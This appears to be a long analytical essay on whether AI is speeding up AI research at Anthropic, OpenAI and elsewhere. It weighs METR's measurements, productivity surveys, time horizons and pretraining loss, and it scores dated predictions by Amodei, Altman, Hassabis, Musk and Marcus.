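LeCun's company trains on video. Some video models try to predict every pixel of the next frame, but he wants a system to predict at the level of objects and concepts. Such a system could predict that a glass pushed off a table will break, without working out where each splinter will land.

LeCun said in January that he could not imagine building agents that lack the ability to predict what their actions will do. Since then, language models have worked as agents on software for many hours at a time, which counts against the strongest form of his view. He could answer that mistakes in software are usually easy to undo. An agent that cannot predict what a change will do can make it, run the tests and reverse it, whereas a robot cannot put a broken glass back together. Mistakes in most AI research are also easy to undo, except in large training runs, so LeCun could be right about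 robots without this doing much to slow AI's acceleration of its own research.

The loop also does not have to be limited to language models. If AGI needs world models or continual learning, automated researchers could work on inventing them. LeCun's alternative is not ready to replace language models. According to 程, LeCun's own best case is to show within five years that he is on the right path. But the loop can move beyond language models only if automated researchers can invent new methods, which they have so far done badly.

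### How original AI research has to be

Anthropic responds that AI research seldom needs much originality, because most progress comes from steady work between rare great ideas. It quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is automating the perspiration.

A test by the AI company Prime Intellect supports this. Agents without internet access tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a given standard. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect found that none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and that everything in the winning recipes resembled published techniques. Even so, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models because they chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results more sensibly. So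 a model can make real progress by combining known techniques, and some models have much better research judgment than others.

But not all steady work is this easy to automate. SDPO is one useful training method among many, the kind of modest advance that Anthropic says makes up most of progress, yet the models could not match it even when they knew about it. The two questions Kirgis and colleagues used also came from ordinary conference papers. Agents do very well at improving a score with known techniques, but much worse when they have to work out what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the work at frontier labs is of each kind.

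Rare ideas could also have a disproportionate effect on progress. Suppose people have a great idea every five years, and each one leads to five years of smaller improvements. If AI made those improvements ten times as fast, the labs would run out of them in six months and wait four and a half years for the next great idea, so long-run progress would be no faster. In practice, great ideas seem to last longer than five years, since researchers are still improving models built on the transformer nine years after it appeared. AI could therefore speed up progress for a long time before the lack of a successor held it back, and people with more time to think might find that successor sooner.

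Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might never produce great research judgment, in which case progress could stall until someone found a new approach. This is close to what Hassabis means by missing ingredients. But Anthropic also suggests that judgment may be like explaining why a joke is funny, an ability models lacked for a long time before gaining it.

Until that happens, Anthropic expects people to supply the direction, which it puts at less than a tenth of the work. Kirgis and colleagues' tests, which they call shadow evaluations, suggest that it is hard to give all of that direction at the start. People had given the agents a good question, but the agents still went wrong on smaller choices that came up within the first few hours. In a lab, somebody would probably have checked on the personas agent at the end of the first day and told it to go back and use better data.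 An hour of a researcher's time might have saved the other five days. The test deliberately excluded such help, so it can't show how much an agent with an occasional supervisor would have achieved.

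## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Researchers at the labs already supervise agents every day, so it should be possible to measure how much the agents help. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. They cover the code its engineers write, the work its researchers get done and how fast its models improve. The rate of improvement matters most for Amodei's loop, which needs better models to arrive sooner, but it is also the hardest to attribute to AI.

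### Code written

Anthropic measures how many of the lines of code its staff merge into the company's codebase were written by Claude. By its count, Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, to 80% or more by May 2026. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Even for merged code, 80% is probably too low, because the count omits some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code wasn't typed by a person either.

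The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up engineers' work. If an engineer spent a tenth of her week typing code, Claude would save her only half a day by writing all of it.

Code merged per person is a better measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose more steeply in 2026, when agents started working alone for longer, leading to the eightfold increase that made code review a bottleneck. Both changes in the trend came when staff changed how they used Claude, so AI is very likely the cause. Anthropic also doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad their code.

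But Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they shouldn't be counted as four years of work saved, because Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

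The amount of code has grown elsewhere too. GitHub, where programmers build most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, though software has hardly become 14 times as useful.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, argues that the extra code suggests a helpful technology but not "a great leap". That is a fair reading of the code, but Anthropic had other evidence, including its test of speeding up training code.

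### Work done per researcher

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the extra tools and long-postponed repairs that inflate the line count should not have inflated the answers.

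The respondents had to imagine working without AI, though, and some had not worked without it for months. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because of METR's research on how badly programmers judge such gains.

The best-known part of that research is a randomised trial from early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

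The slowdown is out of date, because the agents of 2026 can do far more than the tools in the trial. The developers' mistake is more relevant to Anthropic's poll. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their real speedup would be about 2.7 times. Their error could be smaller, because a large gain may be easier to judge than a small one. It could also be larger, because people may remember when an agent did a week's work in an afternoon and forget the time they lost to its mistakes.

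In February 2026, METR (2026) reported newer data from its attempts to update the trial, which pointed towards a speed-up. But by then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR was therefore testing AI on the less promising tasks, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

METR's *Notes* describes an alternative that lets people keep using AI. Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's own technical staff to see whether such transcripts could provide an upper limit on the time saved. The estimate is only an upper limit because people give agents many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

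METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The March poll has a larger sample, with 130 respondents, but it still depends on people's impressions.

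Even a correct figure for individual researchers would overstate the speedup in the company's research, because the researchers share a limited supply of chips. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which making everyone four times as productive on the same chips speeds up research by a factor of about 2.1. If everyone is 2.7 times as productive, as in the correction above, the factor is about 1.7.

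### Time horizons

If research has sped up, models should be improving faster. The best-known measure of their progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder, so METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as task length increases. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

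AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, however quickly the model works. It does not mean that the model can work for that long.

Anthropic says that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It illustrates this with three of its own models. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. These figures do not show an acceleration, because the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Three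 models from one company are too few to establish a change in the trend, especially since some releases improve on their predecessors much more than others.

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To measure a horizon of a week, it would need tasks that take people a week or more, and skilled people to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

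A model can also pass an automatic test without doing the job well. METR found that even when recent AI agents' fixes passed the tests in SWE-bench, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The time horizon could therefore grow quickly while researchers still have to repair much of what the models produce.

Time horizons also cannot show whether people or agents found the improvements, even when the horizons double every four months.

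### Has the index sped up because of AI?

Progress on broader tests sped up before AI could have done much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. At that time, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI studied four measures and found that progress accelerated on three of them around this time. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that, which may be why progress on it did not accelerate.

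A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without AI systems helping with the research. This makes it harder to interpret METR's finding about Anthropic, which is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The main estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

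METR's other analyses of the data gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread. The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Reasoning models would explain this pattern if Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That delay would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes the other labs, since OpenAI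 had already sped up.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% applies only to the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but that does not fully answer Tadepalli's point about research compute.

Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. A year of sustained fast progress does not settle whether it is, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, when agents were too weak to be the reason.

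### What twice as fast would imply

If AI is the main cause, it must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

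If researchers and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and the supply of chips has not changed, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also get harder to find, so AI would have to help more each month to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra's final estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is that researchers are now working about ten times as fast.

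By her account, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models. She thinks this agrees surprisingly well with her estimate. But if the staff overestimate their gain as much as the developers in METR's trial did, the real gain is about eight times, which would still agree with her estimate. The agreement also cannot show that AI caused the acceleration, because the calculation assumes it did. If nostalgebraist is right, better reinforcement learning produced much of the extra progress, and the researchers' speed-up could be far smaller.

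Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of r, breaks the loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026): better models do more research work, more work produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. He reasons that if AI caused the acceleration, the first step is stronger than he had thought. If AI did not cause it, progress must have become easier to make for a given amount of research, so the third step is stronger.

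He is less sure about the second step, where a shortage of chips could hold research back. He thinks that doubling the pace mainly through extra labour rules out the most pessimistic claims about chips, but that a shortage could still slow research later. He therefore expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely.

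### OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI is speeding up research throughout the industry, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. The most striking evidence of this second speedup comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability that it gives to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0.92 if the probability is 40%, and 0.22 if it is 80%. The average over all the words in a large sample is the model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

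In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. He published the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

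Two days later METR published an analysis of the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

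The sevenfold figure is high in large part because it compares a rapid advance with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had more or less stalled. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reduced the loss by 0.08, as much as the old trend line falls in more than three and a half years. After that, OpenAI's base models barely improved for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

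Part of the stall may be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, later models would look worse than they were. This could make the earlier years look too flat, but could not explain the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

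In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests a simple explanation for the fall in loss, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem (gw, 2026). Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined that ordinary human research with chips it had not previously been able to use well. A few larger training runs over the next five or six months would sharply reduce the loss without any help from AI.

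OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used, so outsiders cannot test this properly. If the new models used vastly more compute, larger runs might explain most of the fall. Otherwise, OpenAI must have found better methods or data, but human researchers could have found them. The test also used code, so adding more code to the training data could have improved the score more than it improved the models in general.

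Pachocki does not say that AI caused the fall. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he probably does not think AI already caused one in 2026.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. A company can therefore make great progress while its models' pretraining loss hardly changes, as OpenAI did before 2026.

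The reverse also seems possible, since the sharp change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the Epoch index or in METR's own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. A model that predicts text better but benefits less from extra reasoning could show a large improvement in loss and an ordinary gain on tests. If OpenAI has sped up a second time, the speedup is clear in only one of these measures.

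| Measure | When progress sped up | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best model from any company | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

### Amodei's claim that AI is now the main cause

In September 2026, before METR had finished its assessment, Amodei wrote that the acceleration he had seen since the summer was "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He was using the term more loosely than Anthropic had in June, when it wrote that "we are not there yet".

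The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is good. Amodei's date is harder to confirm, because the change in the company's index came in October 2025, well before the summer, but progress may have sped up further since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for its Haiku model, and that METR reached 1.9 by including additional internal models. He adds that anyone looking only at public models could see a steady rate with one jump, at Mythos.

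METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also somewhat supports the summer date. METR thinks the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The evidence is weakest for the word "primarily," which is accurate if METR's estimate of AI's share is correct but not if Tadepalli's lower estimate is.

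Anthropic's formal statements were also more cautious than its chief executive's essay. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, the company told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it had already met it.

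Critics have questioned the motives behind such claims. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in response to Anthropic's June account that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Scientific American noted that Anthropic published the account days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and not long after investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion. A company selling shares benefits if people believe that its product can build better products. But Amodei made his September claim while arguing for limits on his own company, and METR, which had no shares to sell, found a similar acceleration.

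His claim about the rest of the industry has less public support. gw's ordinary explanation could account for OpenAI's loss curve, and Pachocki's avalanche is a possibility for 2027. At Google DeepMind, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on training is a real but very small contribution from AI. In late November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other labs to publish their loss figures, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows that its loss has also fallen over time, but warns that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds, which may be the source of much of Anthropic's acceleration.

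## How the lab leaders' dated predictions have turned out

Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about the next few years, so it helps to know how well they and other leaders have forecast so far. Several of their dated predictions have reached their deadlines, and a few more will within weeks.

### Rules for scoring

The rules for judging these predictions come first, because it is easy to be too generous or too harsh after the event. The speaker's exact words count, including words like "might", which headlines tend to drop. Time runs from the day he spoke, so a prediction of "three to six months" missed if the event took longer than six. Undefined terms mean what most listeners would have understood. A claim that names no company covers the whole industry, but the speaker's own company is also worth checking because he knows it best.

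A prediction that something "may" happen can never be strictly wrong, but it is also not very informative, so the table still records whether the event happened. "Open" means the deadline falls after 5 December 2026.

Two of the forecasters, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, do not run any of the three labs discussed so far. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticized today's approach to AI.

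| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, 2024 | First human trials of Isomorphic Labs' drugs | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
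| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Marcus, 2025 | No AI system solves more than four of ten set tasks | End of 2025 | Met |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that finds new insights, "likely" | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant, "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The beginnings, "maybe", of an effect on junior jobs and internships | End of 2026 | Partly met |
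| OpenAI executives, September 2026 | An internal AGI system | End of 2026 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do most, maybe all, of software engineers' work | 20 January 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Robotics "may" have its breakout moment | January 2027 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, possibly in 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |

### Ninety per cent of the code

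Amodei made his best-known prediction in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. According to the transcript, he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and said it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not name a particular company.

For the industry as a whole, the 90% prediction missed by a wide margin. After six months, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough source, but 25% is so far below 90% that a better estimate would hardly change the grade.

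The prediction was closer to correct at Anthropic, but still wrong. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction, estimated that AI wrote around half of the code the company merged. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% if it had included scripts that people ran once and threw away. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, based this partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

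Amodei did not clearly admit the miss. He told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that people should not put much trust in his off-the-cuff figures, but noted that others often misquote him, for example by dropping the "may" from his twelve-month prediction.

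Redwood Research also estimated how bad the miss was. A range of three to six months suggests that Amodei thought AI was about 65% likely to reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Suppose a sceptic had given that outcome 75%. Forecasters often compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale, on which the sceptic would beat Amodei by

log₂(0.75/0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

Redwood Research's author had expected the prediction to fail and expected to win "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did. This is a modest loss on one question, but a forecaster who lost that much on every question would be a poor guide.

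The author expected Anthropic to reach 90% after nine to fifteen months. By the fourteenth month, May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude, which is probably a slight undercount. Amodei was therefore right about the direction, but the date he predicted was probably at least half a year too early, even for his own company.

Amodei's twelve-month prediction came due in March 2026. That January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The company's official count four months later is hard to reconcile with that figure unless Cherny was including throwaway scripts. The technology blog Daring Fireball had expected the prediction to look laughable after a year, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code, though it offered no data. It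 objected that Amodei had made the change sound too simple, because AI was also writing a lot of software that nobody would otherwise have written.

In the same March 2025 answer, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. This prediction has been more accurate than the percentages, since people at Anthropic still chose the goals more than a year later.

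### The whole job of a software engineer

At Davos, Amodei went further, saying that models "might be six to 12 months away" from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The six-month mark passed in July 2026, and the 12-month mark is 20 January 2027.

Whether "most" comes true depends on how one divides up the job. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions without needing any corrections. By that measure, it already does most of these tasks from start to finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, reports that in the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The two companies may count corrections differently, and both have released better models since.

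The prediction of "all" is very unlikely to come true by January, because a senior engineer also decides what the team should build next quarter, and Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals. The stronger version that Kahn reported from Davos, in which models replace the work of all software developers within a year, is on course to be clearly wrong.

In Paris, Amodei forecast powerful AI for 2026 or 2027, so that prediction is also due soon. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if powerful AI did not arrive by early 2027. The deadline for his Paris test of the loop, a 50% rise in productivity by the end of 2025, has already passed. Nobody can score the test properly, because causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025.

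### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company announced the intern on 6 September. Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference later that month, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

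OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. That is a good reason to look closely at the evidence, but the definition is fair, because most human interns also work on tasks that somebody else has defined.

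Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. If every researcher left one agent running day and night, the ratio would be about three, even if the agent achieved little.

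OpenAI also has evidence that the work is useful. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. However, the figure for human interventions covers tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. High-level planning also remained a tiny part of agents' work.

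Outside evidence fits the definition fairly well. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on a six-day project but made poor decisions about its direction, roughly as one might expect of an intern working unsupervised for a week. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. The prediction should therefore count as met, unless "intern" means someone who is learning to become a researcher.

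Altman was also right about a less specific prediction. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could find novel insights. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that description, though they don't meet Hassabis's demand for new theories.

### Musk's dates for AGI

Musk has been predicting AI smarter than people for much longer. AGIRecord, a website that collects such forecasts, quotes a 2020 *New York Times* interview in which he expected AI to be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). A month later, when asked how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported in December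 that he had moved the date to 2026 or a little later.

In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be "no later than next year". By 31 August he was predicting that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

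Between April 2024 and September 2026, a little over 29 months, Musk's main date moved 24 months later. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) accuses him of changing it quietly and of making errors that always favour his companies' share prices. Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply. *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists robot manufacturing, robotaxis and AI models among Musk's promises that fell short in 2025.

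His latest date could still be right despite his poor record, because AI has improved enormously since 2024, and someone who predicts the same event every year will eventually be right if it happens at all. But people can learn almost nothing from his date that they couldn't learn from the technology itself.

### A test with paid work

Predictions that AI will do all human work need a broader test than mathematics or code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year.

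In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of freelance projects. A project counts as a success if the work is at least as good as a professional's. Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" with Astra. Freelance projects are only a small sample of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, but Astra's result counts against his claim.

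The same figures give reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will remain far from doing human jobs. The best score rose from 2.5% to about 41% in roughly a year, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Another increase of that size by the end of 2027 would bring the score to about 95%.

Two scores are very weak evidence of a trend, and the projects that agents still fail may be much harder than the ones they now complete. Even a score of 95% would fall short of Musk's standard of doing anything digital at a superhuman level. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in 2027, and a 95% score would be much closer to that, at least for work done on a computer.

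### Predictions from the cautious side

Hassabis's most specific missed target was for Isomorphic Labs' first human trials, which had still not begun by mid-November 2026, almost a year after the deadline. So he was too optimistic about one of the slow, physical processes he expects to hold AI back.

His Davos remark about robotics is hard to score because he may not have meant to give a date. When Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time the three of them met again, he said that robotics "may have its sort of breakout moment", but in the same sentence he discussed what the labs would need if self-improvement fell short. Around the same time, he told Bloomberg that a breakthrough in physical intelligence was about 18 months away, or mid-2027. In September 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was even close to 1% as productive as a person.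 Unless something changes by January, robotics will not have had its breakout within the year.

Hassabis also told the World Economic Forum audience that AI would begin to affect junior jobs and internships in 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI was likely to offer few human internships, which fits this prediction, but one AI company is a very small sample.

Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. He had agreed on the tasks with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores statements by many people, found that AI could perhaps do one of them. In September 2026, Marcus still put the number at about zero.

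That figure soon looked too low. One of the tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and Anthropic published its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that same month. Marcus could object that one famous proof doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary ones, but by late autumn AI had converted so much mathematics that he would have trouble defending a zero.

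Some cautious forecasts have turned out badly. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at perhaps 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice as high, Christiano lost at least one bit to him on a logarithmic score, about as much as Amodei lost over the 90% prediction.

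LeCun's claims usually have no deadline. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could answer questions like that. According to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in 2026 that training language models is "never" going to produce human-level intelligence. A language model that reached human-level intelligence would refute this claim, but no number of failures could confirm it.

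### Judging skill from a few public statements

These scores are too few to rank the forecasters, and they overlap. Musk's three misses are one prediction that he repeated, and Amodei's two misses come from a single answer.

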